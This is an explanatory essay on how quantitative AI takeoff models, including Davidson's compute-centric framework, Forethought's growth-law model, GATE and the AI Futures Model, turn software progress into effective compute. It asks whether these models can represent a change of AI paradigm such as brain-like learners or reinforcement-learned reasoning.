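# How quantitative models of AI takeoff represent a change of paradigm

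## How takeoff models turn research into effective compute

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from doing a modest share of human intellectual work to being able to do all of it. Takeoff models are mathematical forecasts of how long this period will last, and their results depend heavily on what happens once AI systems do AI research themselves. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) defined takeoff speed as the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could readily automate 100% of them. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) instead estimate how many years of progress, at the recent pace, would fit into one year once AI can do all AI research.

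The mathematics of takeoff models comes from the economics of growth, where research improves technology and better technology raises output. To apply it to AI, forecasters need a number for how advanced AI is. They usually use effective compute, which combines the amount of computation used to train an AI system with the quality of the methods that use that computation.

### Training compute, scaling laws and software

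Developers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, and the compute used to train the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. A language model's training compute is proportional to its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) multiplied by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in its training data. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, drawing on 2022 work by Hoffmann and colleagues, adds that a developer using compute optimally should increase both at about the same rate. A hundred times the compute would then be used to train a model with roughly ten times the parameters on ten times the data.

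Model performance improves fairly predictably with training compute. Researchers train a series of models of different sizes, plot their errors against training compute, and fit a curve called a scaling law. Developers use it to predict how a larger model will perform before they pay to train it. Eth and Davidson (2025) point out in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that OpenAI forecast certain properties of GPT-4 from models that took less than a thousandth of its compute.

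Performance also improves when compute stays the same, because reaching a given level of performance takes less training compute over time. This decline is called algorithmic progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the compute required, so efficiency doubles when the requirement halves. By the paper's figures, the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 a year.

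Davidson puts both sources of progress into one product:

effective compute = software × physical compute

Suppose a company can afford a training run of 10^25 FLOP, and its researchers find an algorithm that reaches any given result with half the compute. The next run still uses 10^25 FLOP, but it produces the model that 2 × 10^25 FLOP would have produced before. Effective compute has doubled, just as it would have if the company had doubled its chips. If the company also doubles its chips, effective compute is four times what it was at the start. Physical compute is dollars spent times FLOP per dollar, so the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of software efficiency, FLOP per dollar and spending.

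In this literature, "software" means everything that improves AI apart from more compute. It includes algorithms, training data, fine-tuning (further training for particular skills), scaffolding (programs that link a model to tools or to copies of itself), and techniques that let a finished model think for longer.

The product is useful in practice because it lets a forecaster keep using an old scaling law. If a curve f gives performance f(C) for training compute C with the software of 2020, then performance with software S times as good is f(S × C). Each discovery raises S, which moves the developer further along the same curve.

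### Putting a number on one research result

Takeoff models need a way to convert discoveries into equivalent amounts of compute. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) provided one in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, which compares techniques that improve a model after its main training. For each technique, they asked how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement. They used this measure because benchmarks have different units, and a gain of five percentage points on one test may reflect a larger advance than the same gain on another.

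The calculation goes as follows. Take a model that used training compute C, spent optimally, and measure its performance without the technique. Measure the performance of a model with the same C and the technique. Then estimate C′, the compute that the old method would need to catch up. The compute-equivalent gain is the ratio of the two requirements:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

If the old method would need 5 × 10^24 FLOP to match what the new one does with 10^24, the gain is 5. A real example is Toolformer, a language model with 6.7 billion parameters that was taught to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It then beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 took about 20 times as much training compute and, because it still scored lower, they put the gain on those tests above 20.

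The ratio depends on the test used to measure it. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, has a gain above 3,900 at following instructions and no gain on many other language benchmarks. The ratio also depends on the family of models used as the baseline, and it can change with model size. For example, asking a model to reason step by step typically helps large models more than small ones. Davidson and colleagues therefore offer the ratio as a rough guide to a technique's importance, and they warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark may not be worth as much overall as five times the compute. A single value of S that combines every advance doesn't capture these differences.

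### The feedback loop

People have done most of the research that raises S so far. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes what changes when AI takes over this work. Better AI systems amount to a larger and faster research workforce, which then produces even better AI systems. Older technologies have had similar loops (better chips run better chip-design tools), but people remained a large part of the process. As AI takes on more of the research, each advance speeds up more of the work that leads to the next.

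The loop could run fastest in software, because a developer can use an improved system almost at once, while better hardware takes time to manufacture. Many modellers therefore hold the stock of chips fixed and ask whether software progress could keep accelerating on its own, an outcome called a software intelligence explosion. Eth and Davidson, and later Davidson and Houlden, call the AI that starts it ASARA, meaning AI systems that fully automate AI research and development.

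Automating AI research does not guarantee that progress accelerates, because improvements also get harder to find. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy example in which AI systems write papers. One system writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software, after which the same hardware can run two systems. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the two systems need three months to write the next six papers, and four systems then need four and a half months to write eighteen. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing. If each doubling instead takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the two systems write the next three papers in a month and a half, and later intervals shrink so quickly that even an endless series of doublings would take eight months in total. The dividing line is a requirement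 that exactly doubles each time, which keeps every interval at two months.

### The growth law

Economists express the same contest in the semi-endogenous growth law, which goes back to a 1995 paper by Charles Jones. Growth in this law comes from research, but a constant research effort yields ever slower growth, so steady growth needs a rising effort. Its appeal is partly historical: the number of researchers grew exponentially over the twentieth century while economic growth stayed roughly constant, and many rival theories struggle with that fact. Davidson and Houlden's version for AI, in Forethought's notation and without the constants that only set the starting speed, has three parts:

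dS/dt ∝ R^λ × S^(1−β)

R = L^α × C^(1−α)

L ∝ S

S is the level of software, and dS/dt is its rate of improvement. R is research input, which combines cognitive labour L with C, here the compute available for experiments. The exponent α is the weight given to labour. At α = 0.5, labour and compute count equally, and doubling labour alone raises R by about 41%.

The exponent λ represents the penalty for working in parallel. Two teams may chase the same idea, and some steps have to wait for others, so when λ is below 1, doubling the research input less than doubles progress. The exponent β represents how much harder improvements become to find as the software gets better. The larger β is, the more each advance reduces the proportional growth that the same effort can achieve afterwards. The third line adds the feedback from software to research. Once AI does all the research, labour is proportional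 to the quality of the software, because software that is twice as good lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers.

To see whether progress speeds up, divide the first line by S, which gives the proportional growth rate g:

g ∝ R^λ × S^(−β)

With experiment compute fixed, R rises in proportion to L^α, and therefore to S^α. Substituting this leaves

g ∝ S^(λα−β)

Each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λα−β), and it multiplies the time until the next doubling by the inverse, 2^(β−λα). The doublings come faster and faster if λα is larger than β. Davidson and Houlden define the returns to software research as

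r = λα / β

so the condition for acceleration is r > 1. At r = 1 software grows exponentially at a constant rate, and below 1 it slows down.

We can also read r as a ratio of growth rates. Suppose research labour grows at a steady rate while experiment compute stays fixed. Software can then grow at a steady rate only if λα times the growth rate of labour equals β times the growth rate of software. The growth rate of software divided by that of labour is therefore λα/β, which is r. This means r is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles, so researchers can estimate it from records of a period when people did the research.

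Cunningham and colleagues reach an equivalent condition by adding two feedback effects, each expressed as an elasticity (the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another). The first is the direct effect of existing efficiency on new improvements, and the second is its effect through AI's contribution to research. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the sum exceeds 1. In Davidson and Houlden's symbols, the sum is (1 − β) + λα, which exceeds 1 exactly when λα exceeds β.

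### Two runs of the law

Forethought's median values are α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, which give r = 1.2. When software doubles, the doubled workforce multiplies the pace of progress by 2^0.3, a 23% increase. Harder problems multiply it by 2^(−0.25), a 16% decrease. Together, they make progress only about 3.5% faster than before.

The table compares possible outcomes from a starting doubling time of 30 days. It keeps λα at 0.3 and changes only β, the rate at which improvements get harder to find.

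| | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 2.5 (β = 0.12) | 30 days | 26 | 23 | 21 | 18 | 16 | 135 days |
| r = 1.2 (β = 0.25) | 30 days | 29 | 28 | 27 | 26 | 25 | 165 days |
| r = 0.6 (β = 0.50) | 30 days | 34 | 40 | 45 | 52 | 60 | 262 days |

In every row, software doubles six times, making it 64 times as good. At r = 2.5 this takes four and a half months, and the next doubling will be faster still. At r = 0.6 it takes almost nine months, and the sixth doubling takes twice as long as the first. Software can therefore improve a great deal in the first year even when r is below 1 and progress is slowing.

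Whether progress accelerates depends on r alone, but how sharply it does so also depends on λα, so the size of the parallel penalty matters too. Eth and Davidson leave the penalty out. From the same one-month start, their successive doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days at r = 0.7, and 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days in their accelerating case, which corresponds to r = 3.

If r is fixed above 1, the intervals shrink so fast that infinitely many fit into a finite time, about 256 days for the top row. No one takes this literally. Davidson and Houlden make r fall towards zero as software nears an assumed ceiling.

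### How firm the law is

The evidence on r does not settle which row applies. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields of AI research, and stress that these rest on limited data and stylised assumptions. Forethought's median of 1.2 started as an estimate of 1.4 for image recognition. Forethought raised it to about 4 to include new capabilities and improvements made after training, then lowered it in three steps to account for the lack of growth in experiment compute, the fixed scale of hardware and returns that worsen over time. Several of these adjustments are larger than the difference between 1.2 and 1, and Forethought's final range is 0.4 to 3.6.

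The formula for R also assumes that labour can make up for a shortage of experiment compute without limit, since R keeps rising with L even if C never changes. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Whitfill and Wu, treats the ease of this substitution as a parameter, the elasticity of substitution, which Davidson and Houlden set at 1. If the elasticity is below 1, a fixed stock of compute caps research input, however many AI researchers a company runs. Growth can then accelerate without bound only if β is negative, meaning each improvement makes the next one easier. In that case, a constant number of human researchers could have set off the explosion without any AI.

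In Forethought's model, the level of software, S, doubles when the same compute can run twice as many copies of the AI, or when some other improvement speeds up research by as much as twice as many copies would. Davidson and Houlden estimate that training efficiency has recently doubled every six months, counting techniques applied after training. They shorten this to three months for S because they judge that a more capable researcher adds more than a second copy of the old one. A discovery can thus go through two conversions before it enters the law, first from better performance into training compute and then from training compute into an equivalent number of workers.

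These conversions have to cover very different discoveries. Chan and colleagues list novel paradigms among software advances, alongside more efficient training and better research management, and Eth and Davidson count the general idea behind deep learning as software too. In the growth law, a faster training routine and an idea on the scale of deep learning both raise S by some number of doublings and leave α, λ, β and the scaling law unchanged. That describes the training routine almost literally, but it is less clear how well it describes a discovery that changes the kind of system.

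## What counts as a change of paradigm

Forecasters usually use "new paradigm" to mean a discovery that changes the kind of system being built. The modern sense of the word "paradigm" comes from *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), by the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. Kuhn thought that a mature science alternates between normal science and revolutions. In normal science, researchers share a set of theories, instruments and standards, and use them to solve puzzles they expect to be solvable, so solutions accumulate. In a revolution, they revise that shared set, usually because persistent anomalies have shaken their confidence in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* stresses that Kuhn saw revolutions as different in kind from normal science, not just as periods of faster progress. Science can even lose explanations in a revolution, because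 the new theory may not explain everything the old one did.

Kuhn used "paradigm" for the whole set of commitments a scientific community shares and, more narrowly, for a model piece of research that others imitate, such as Newton's *Principia*. The philosopher Margaret Masterman complained that he used it in many other ways too. Writers on AI also use the word in several senses.

Kuhn also claimed that rival paradigms are incommensurable, meaning they have no common measure. According to the same encyclopedia's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, they address different problems with different methods and concepts. For example, Ptolemy counted the Sun as a planet but not the Earth, and Copernicus did the reverse. Kuhn repeatedly denied that this makes theories impossible to compare. Scientists still judge them by accuracy, scope, simplicity and other values, though they can reasonably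 disagree about how much each value matters.

Effective compute is a shared measure for AI systems. It is easier to defend than a shared measure for theories, because researchers can give two systems the same test and count the correct answers. But forecasters must still decide how much weight to give each test. InstructGPT improved enormously at following instructions but not at all on many other tests, so its overall effective-compute multiplier depends on those weights.

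### A definition for modellers

Kuhn described paradigm changes in communities of scientists. A field's ideas can change while the performance of its machines stays on trend, so a modeller needs a definition based on quantities in the model. In a takeoff model, a paradigm change is a change in the design of AI systems that alters how capabilities depend on compute and data, or which capabilities depend on them. A refinement only raises efficiency, so the old scaling law still works once the forecaster multiplies compute by a larger efficiency factor S. After a paradigm change, the forecaster needs a new curve, a new input or both.

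Few advances are pure refinements. Asking a model to reason step by step, for example, helps large models more than small ones, so strictly speaking it changes the shape of the curve. A practical test is whether the old curve, rescaled by a single number, still predicts well enough over the range of the forecast. The same advance could then count as a refinement in a forecast that covers a tenfold increase in compute and as a paradigm change in one that covers a millionfold increase.

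People can use "new AI paradigm" to mean changes of very different depth. The mildest is a new architecture, a different arrangement of the parts inside a neural network. Developers still train the network by adjusting its parameters to fit data, and they can still plot its errors against training compute. The new curve may be a shifted copy of the old one or have a different slope.

A new way of allocating compute is a larger change. Developers might use less compute to train a network to predict text and more to have it practise on problems, or they might let the finished network think for longer before it answers. The network's design can stay the same, but total compute no longer determines performance, because two developers with the same total can divide it differently. A takeoff model that represents this properly needs at least two compute inputs, each with its own curve relating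 it to performance.

The deepest change is a move from today's kind of trained network to a different kind of system. In *Foom and Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on brain-like AI, expects such a change. He thinks that large language models (LLMs) belong to the wrong class of algorithm and that someone will eventually find a far more powerful one. Today's curves of performance against compute would then be irrelevant.

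### Paradigm change and discontinuity

A discontinuity is a jump in the level of a measured trend. Discontinuities and new paradigms can occur without each other, though people arguing about takeoff often treat a discontinuity as the sign of a new paradigm.

| | No jump in the trend | Jump in the trend |
|---|---|---|
| No paradigm change | The steady fall in the training compute needed to match GPT-2 | A developer suddenly trains a model with a hundred times the previous record compute, using existing methods |
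| Paradigm change | Copernicus's astronomy, whose predictions were at first no more accurate than Ptolemy's | Brain-like AI, if it arrives as Byrnes expects |

If a developer spends a hundred times the previous record on a model, the result may be startling, but the old scaling law would have predicted roughly how good it would be. A modeller can represent this by raising physical compute at that date and leaving every equation unchanged. Copernicus's case needs the opposite treatment, because the accuracy of predictions does not change on that date but progress afterwards follows a different course. Counting past paradigm changes by looking for jumps in a graph will therefore miss changes like his.

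A new AI paradigm could also start out worse than existing systems. Byrnes expects one to spend years as an obscure research topic, because it won't attract much money or attention until it can do things that LLMs can't. He still expects a jump in the trend, because he guesses it would take at most two years to get from a system that seems irrelevant to one far better than people at almost everything. He allows that a single training run might produce the most important part of that improvement. If the same progress took twenty years, the paradigm would be just as new, but the trend might show no jump.

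### Hard cases

Before transformers, language models were mostly recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time and carry forward a running summary. A transformer can look back directly at every earlier token in its input. Byrnes points out that a 2020 paper on scaling laws plotted both transformers and LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network, and that their curves do not coincide. This shows that architecture matters, but it doesn't settle whether the transformer was a new paradigm. If an LSTM needs ten times the compute of a transformer to reach the same error at every scale, multiplying the transformer's compute by ten reproduces the LSTM's curve, and the transformer is a refinement. If the LSTM needs three times the compute at a small scale and fifty times at a large one, no single multiplier converts one curve into the other. Classifying the change therefore requires measuring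 the gap at several scales.

A reader of Byrnes's post commented that several newer architectures match the transformer without substantially beating it, and inferred that most gains come from scale. Another replied that these architectures may share a limit because they all take the same approach, and that a different approach might not have that limit. Under either explanation, a new architecture is not necessarily a new paradigm.

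Reinforcement-learned reasoning changes how developers spend compute. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts problems and receives a reward when it succeeds, so developers can keep training it on tasks for which no one has written a good solution. This change may have affected data from METR, an organisation that measures how long the tasks AI systems can complete would take a human. That length has grown faster since 2024, when companies began to scale up RL a lot, according to Daniel Kokotajlo in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). He thinks the increase in RL is a plausible explanation for the faster growth, though the timing alone does not prove it.

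He also expects the effect to fade as RL becomes the larger part of training compute. A developer that raises RL from 1% to 50% of a fixed budget multiplies its RL compute by fifty, but can then only double it before using the whole budget. If he is right, forecasters could approximate the effect as a one-time gain in S spread over a few years, though they would still need a separate figure for RL compute to predict when the gain would end. The choice greatly affects forecasts. Assuming purely exponential growth and keeping Kokotajlo's other settings from December 2025, the model predicts AI that could replace a developer's entire coding staff in 2034. If the recent doubling time of about four months continues, the date is 2030.

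Continual learning is harder to classify because the term describes an ability, not a mechanism. Developers usually fix a model's parameters before release, while a person keeps learning on the job. Kokotajlo suggests that companies could make up for much of the difference by updating parameters regularly, giving models large collections of files to consult and quickly building new practice environments. A forecaster could reasonably treat these as refinements. A system that turned experience directly into lasting skill would be more than a refinement, because its performance would depend on what it had done since release as well as on its training compute. Two copies of the same model could then perform very differently, which a scaling law with compute as its only input could not account for.

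Improvements in data efficiency, the amount a system learns from each example, are similarly hard to classify. A tenfold improvement helps little where developers have more text than they can use, but a great deal where examples are scarce, such as in a trade that leaves few written records. Under the definition, an improvement is a paradigm change if it changes which skills AI can learn at all, and a refinement if it only lets developers train the same models on less text.

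Byrnes's brain-like learner would be the clearest example of a paradigm change, but it is also the least certain to come about. It is based on the human cortex, the outer part of the brain, which consists of about 100 million repeating units with roughly six layers each. Byrnes thinks the whole cortex runs more or less one learning algorithm, and nobody knows how that algorithm works. Its design has to be simple enough to fit in the genome, and humans invented farming, computers and rockets without any change to it. Byrnes takes this as proof that a general learning algorithm exists and that AI researchers have yet to discover it.

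LLMs, as he describes them, get almost all their power from imitating human text, which takes them quickly to the limits of existing knowledge but not obviously any further. A brain-like learner would learn from scratch, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did. It could also pick up new skills without a new research project for each one, just as a person can learn to control an unfamiliar robot by practising for a few hours.

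His figures follow from this picture. He guesses that such a system could be trained to human level on something like one gaming graphics card, with about a thousandth of the compute that developers used for LLMs in 2022. Getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take between zero and thirty person-years of research, compared with the millions he says are needed in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. Even then, the new system might at first score below an LLM on a test of facts. It might know nothing about cryptocurrency, for example, but after a day of reading know more than any human expert.

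Byrnes does not defend the compute estimate in the post, nor the premise that LLMs will never scale to superintelligence. One reader objected that the cortex does roughly what a transformer does, building a predictive model of the world, so human-level AI might turn out to be an LLM with some additions. Another objected that the brain has about 100 trillion connections. If each corresponds to one parameter, a very rough assumption, the network would need thousands of times the memory of a gaming card. So it remains open whether a brain-like learner would be a new kind of system or a large improvement to the present one. If Byrnes is right, the compute-equivalent gain has no finite value for some tasks. He holds that no LLM will ever build a billion-dollar company without human help, so no amount of compute would let the old method catch up on that task.

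A less familiar possibility is an AI system that stores what it learns in ordinary programs, which it writes, tests and corrects. These programs might eventually do most of the system's work without using a neural network. At first this would look like scaffolding, which forecasters already include in S. As the programs took over, performance would depend less on the compute used to train the network and more on the effort put into the code. Developers might see little change from retraining the network with ten times the compute, but steady progress from adding programs while keeping the same network. That would be a change of paradigm rather than a refinement, even though no single invention would mark when it happened.

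### What each usage implies for a model

Kokotajlo uses "paradigm shifts" for advances such as human-level continual learning and data efficiency. He also wonders whether forecasters should represent new paradigms as a yearly percentage chance of changing the slope of the METR trend. In this sense, paradigm changes are fairly common, and a forecast covering a decade might include several. The modeller has to avoid counting them twice. If changes of this size helped produce the historical trend, its average slope already reflects them, and the model needs an extra term only for changes that are larger or more frequent than before.

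Davidson and Houlden count only qualitatively new forms of progress as changes of paradigm. Under this definition, better transformers and more reinforcement learning are ordinary software progress, and S can include them. Paradigm changes are rare, so the recent record may contain none. An estimate of r from that record reflects how hard it is to keep improving the current kind of system and gives little information about how hard the next kind would be to find or improve.

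For Byrnes, the new paradigm is a different learning algorithm, so it needs a second set of parameters. He explains the difference using philosopher Nick Bostrom's formula, in which the rate of improvement equals the effort applied divided by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of making AI better. Forecasters who expect LLMs to reach superintelligence assume that this difficulty is high and rising, and they predict a fast takeoff only because they expect automated research to increase effort even faster. Byrnes expects the difficulty to be low once the right algorithm is known, so progress would be fast even if research effort did not grow, without the feedback loop that drives the growth law. In that law, β would be small or even negative for the new system, whatever its value for the old one.

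Kokotajlo and Byrnes also disagree about who will find the new paradigm. Kokotajlo expects paradigm shifts to follow soon after AI begins to speed up research dramatically, so their arrival rate (the chance of one per unit of time) depends on S, the quality of existing software. Byrnes expects people to discover the new paradigm, with LLMs as a helpful tool like programming libraries and search engines. In a model built on his view, the arrival rate would barely depend on S, and a new paradigm could appear before AI had automated much research.

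## What each model assumes about the paradigm

Six forecasting models come up repeatedly in arguments about takeoff, and none has a term for the arrival of a new paradigm. In each one, research moves AI along a curve or through a list of milestones that the forecaster fixes before the simulation starts. The modellers generally know this, and several say so. They build the assumption of a fixed path into different parts of their models, so a new paradigm would disrupt each model differently.

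### From a compute requirement to a date

The oldest of the six is a 2020 report, usually called Bio Anchors, by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra used the human brain to estimate how much compute developers would need to train human-level AI. She then forecast how much they would be able to use each year and estimated when they would have enough. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a post that presents a newer model and reviews its predecessors, gives her median date for transformative AI as 2050. Transformative AI means AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution.

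Bio Anchors has no feedback loop. As Davidson describes it, FLOP per dollar doubles every two and a half years, algorithmic efficiency doubles about as often, and spending on the largest training run grows by 3% a year once it reaches roughly $200 billion. The model assumes continuity by having algorithmic efficiency rise at a steady rate, so a breakthrough cannot come early, come late or deliver its gains all at once.

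Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, published in 2023, keeps Cotra's way of estimating the compute needed to train AGI and adds AI's contribution to its own development. It therefore uses one compute requirement for AGI (artificial general intelligence, here AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional) and a lower one for AI that can do only some of those tasks. Davidson's best guess is that training AGI with 2020 algorithms would take 10^36 FLOP, about 300 billion times the largest training run he cites.

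He calls the distance between the two requirements the effective FLOP gap. It is the factor by which effective training compute must grow to get from AI that could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily perform all of them. His best guess is four orders of magnitude, from 10^32 FLOP for 20% of tasks to 10^36 FLOP for 100%. He considers anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible.

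Davidson acknowledges that the evidence for this number is thin. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and he guesses that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which comes to about five orders of magnitude. Comparisons of brain size suggest a smaller gap. A brain 10% larger goes with roughly five more IQ points, so a brain ten times larger might add about 120, if the relationship held that far. A model ten times larger would need about a hundred times the training compute, or two orders of magnitude. But the gap would be larger than five orders of magnitude if AI could learn the first 20% of tasks from examples that take seconds each and needed examples lasting a month for the rest. All of this concerns one family of neural networks or one family of brains, so it gives no direct information about the gap for a different kind of learner, which could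 be a different size.

In each cycle, the simulation calculates the effective compute of the largest training run and looks up the share of tasks that AI can do at that level. It then adds AI labour for those tasks to research and to the wider economy. The extra research improves software and raises FLOP per dollar for the next cycle. Even partial automation raises output a lot. If AI takes over half the tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, which doubles output. Very large numbers of AI workers on the automated half can raise output by up to a further factor of four.

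In the model, crossing four orders of magnitude takes about 12 years with human investment alone and five with automation. Across 10,000 simulations with varying parameters, Davidson found a median takeoff of about three years and a median date of 2043 for AI that could readily automate all cognitive tasks, compared with 2053 in Bio Anchors. He expected superintelligence to follow AGI within a year unless people deliberately slowed down. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he assumed, and the AI Futures Project reports that the model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s when run with newer data.

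The assumption of continuity is built into how the simulation looks up the share of tasks. The thresholds are fixed at 10^32 and 10^36 FLOP, so a software advance brings both closer by the same factor. A discovery that made only the hardest tasks much easier would narrow the gap between the thresholds, but the forecaster sets that gap once, at the start. Choosing a narrow gap can imitate some kinds of jump, but it makes progress steep throughout takeoff, not just after a discovery.

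In March 2025, Epoch AI released GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, which puts a similar mechanism inside a fuller model of the world economy. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu et al., 2025) simulates an imaginary planner who divides the world's output among consumption, chips, other capital, hardware research and software research to maximize the value of consumption over time. Investment raises effective compute, effective compute automates tasks, and automation raises the output available to invest. Software follows the same kind of growth law as in Forethought's model, but with money as the input instead of researchers.

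Three numbers determine the share of tasks that AI can automate: the share at the start (f₀), the effective compute that full automation requires (T), and the gap in orders of magnitude (Δ). While effective compute C is inside the gap,

share automated = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (1 − log₁₀(T/C) / Δ)

Below the gap the share stays at f₀, and above T it is 1. With a gap of four orders of magnitude and almost nothing automated at the start, each tenfold increase in effective compute automates about another 25% of tasks, whichever discovery produced the increase. *GATE* lets modellers substitute any other function, so they could make automation rise in steps instead of steadily. Each step would still come at a fixed amount of effective compute, so an idea could trigger one only by raising effective compute to that amount.

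Both models also assume that inference compute (the compute a finished model uses to do its work) can partly substitute for training compute. In *GATE*'s default settings, running a model with 100 times the usual inference compute is equivalent to training it with ten times the compute, up to a limit. Davidson estimates that this substitution could reduce the training compute needed for full automation by a factor of 10 to 1,000. The models can therefore account for some changes in how developers divide compute between training and inference, such as the arrival of reasoning models, provided the rate of substitution stays the same.

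### Would 2020 algorithms have been enough?

Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts depend on the claim that some finite amount of compute would have been enough to train AGI with the ideas and algorithms of 2020. Davidson makes the claim more exact by supposing that experts in 2020 are given the compute and two to five years to experiment with it before they design the training run. GATE has an equivalent requirement but measures software relative to 2025.

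The premise lets a forecaster use effective compute to measure distance from AGI. If 2020 methods would reach AGI with 10^36 FLOP, the forecaster can treat later discoveries as reductions in that number and estimate how quickly it falls. The forecaster can't do this if no amount of compute would be enough for 2020 methods, because software progress would have no such number to reduce.

Davidson assumes that 2020 methods could produce AGI with enough compute. He also assumes that AGI will in fact come from today's kind of system, but the first assumption can be true without the second. Suppose a brain-like learner reaches AGI with 10^26 FLOP, and 2020 methods would have needed 10^36. A forecaster can still record the discovery as a ten-billion-fold gain in software. But the first assumption gives no reason to expect that gain to arrive gradually. That expectation depends on AGI coming from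 steady improvements to existing methods.

Kokotajlo defended a premise of this kind in a 2021 essay, *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*. He imagined that people in 2020 had a trillion times more computing power and sketched what they might do with it. They could train a huge language model, train an agent on a wide range of games, simulate evolution, or simulate a scanned brain. If at least one of these projects would have worked, then a finite amount of compute would have been enough.

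His list also shows how little someone has to believe to accept the premise. Someone who considers LLMs a dead end could accept it because they think simulated evolution would eventually produce intelligence. The compute requirement would then be enormous, and it would be for a method that no developer plans to use. Bio Anchors gave a 10% chance that training would take even more compute than evolution had used. Davidson reduced this to 4%.

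Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, criticised Bio Anchors in 2021 in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that AI will use computation differently from brains, so the amount a brain uses is almost no guide to the amount AI will need. His objection undermines the method Cotra and Davidson used to estimate how much computation AI would need, though it doesn't show that 2020 algorithms would have failed at every scale.

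A training run of 10^36 FLOP would also face practical difficulties. *GATE* cites a 2024 paper by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, which found that the time it takes to move data around could severely limit training beyond somewhere between 10^28 and 10^31 FLOP. A 10^36 FLOP run is at least 100,000 times larger than that. If developers scaled up an ordinary language model from 3 × 10^24 FLOP to this size, increasing parameters and text at the same rate, they would also need more than half a million times as much text. Nobody can do a run this large to check the compute requirement directly. Forecasters can trust it much more if AGI turns out to resemble systems from 2020 than if it doesn't.

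### Milestones and multipliers

Other models start from the speed of research. One is the takeoff forecast that Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, another forecaster at the AI Futures Project, published with *AI 2027* in April 2025. They listed milestones from a superhuman coder to superintelligence and estimated how long the existing human researchers would need for each step without help from AI. They also estimated how many times faster AI would make research at each milestone, and assumed that this multiplier would rise smoothly in between. If people would need ten years for a step and the multiplier is 50 throughout, the step takes about two and a half months.

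This approach leaves some room for a new paradigm, because an estimate of human-only time can include the time people would need to find one. But the model divides all of that time by the multiplier, so it assumes that AI speeds up the search for a new kind of system as much as it speeds up running experiments or fixing bugs. The *AI 2027* scenario describes new designs, including models that reason in internal vectors instead of written words, but the forecast can represent such an advance only as a change in the speed of research.

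If compute doesn't grow, the values in the forecast imply that each doubling of the multiplier takes between 0.64 and 0.78 times as long as the one before. Forethought's more cautious model, which Davidson and Houlden published in August 2025, puts the probability of an intelligence explosion faster than the median one in *AI 2027* at about 20%.

Davidson and Houlden begin their simulation once ASARA exists and apply the growth law with compute held fixed. They define ASARA so that 30 AI systems, each as capable as a human researcher and thinking 30 times as fast, replace each researcher at an AI company, which increases research labour 900-fold. Because experiments still need compute, they assume that software progress becomes only 2 to 32 times faster than in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. They also assume that software can improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude from its level at ASARA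 before reaching a ceiling, and that r falls by an equal amount with each doubling of software until then.

Forethought estimates about a 60% chance that software alone compresses more than three years of progress at the recent pace into one year, and about a 20% chance that it compresses more than ten. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so three years of progress means a thousandfold increase. Forethought assumes that half of recent progress came from added compute, so software has to make six years of its usual progress to match three years of total progress.

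Davidson and Houlden translate effective compute into ability by assuming that each doubling improves AI by as much as it has in recent years. This assumption depends more than any other in their model on the paradigm staying the same. If a doubling of effective compute began to produce much larger or smaller gains in ability, the forecast would be wrong even if software doubled on schedule and r matched their estimate.

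The AI Futures Model, which replaced the *AI 2027* forecasts in December 2025, combines effective compute with milestones. The AI Futures Project thinks benchmark results now give better evidence about compute requirements than the brain does. It therefore extends METR's trend in task length to estimate how much compute an automated coder requires, which is its name for AI that can replace a developer's coding staff. The extension allows for slower growth in compute and for help from AI in research, and by default assumes each doubling of task length is easier than the last.

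Once AI does the coding, the main limit in the model is research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Faster coding helps less and less, because the developer runs short of compute for experiments. Progress then accelerates through taste alone only if taste improves fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. With Lifland's median settings, taste doesn't improve that fast, and each doubling of research speed from better taste takes 20% longer than the last, though in 38% of simulations the doublings take less and less time. Compute also keeps growing in this model, so AI can reach superintelligence without that acceleration.

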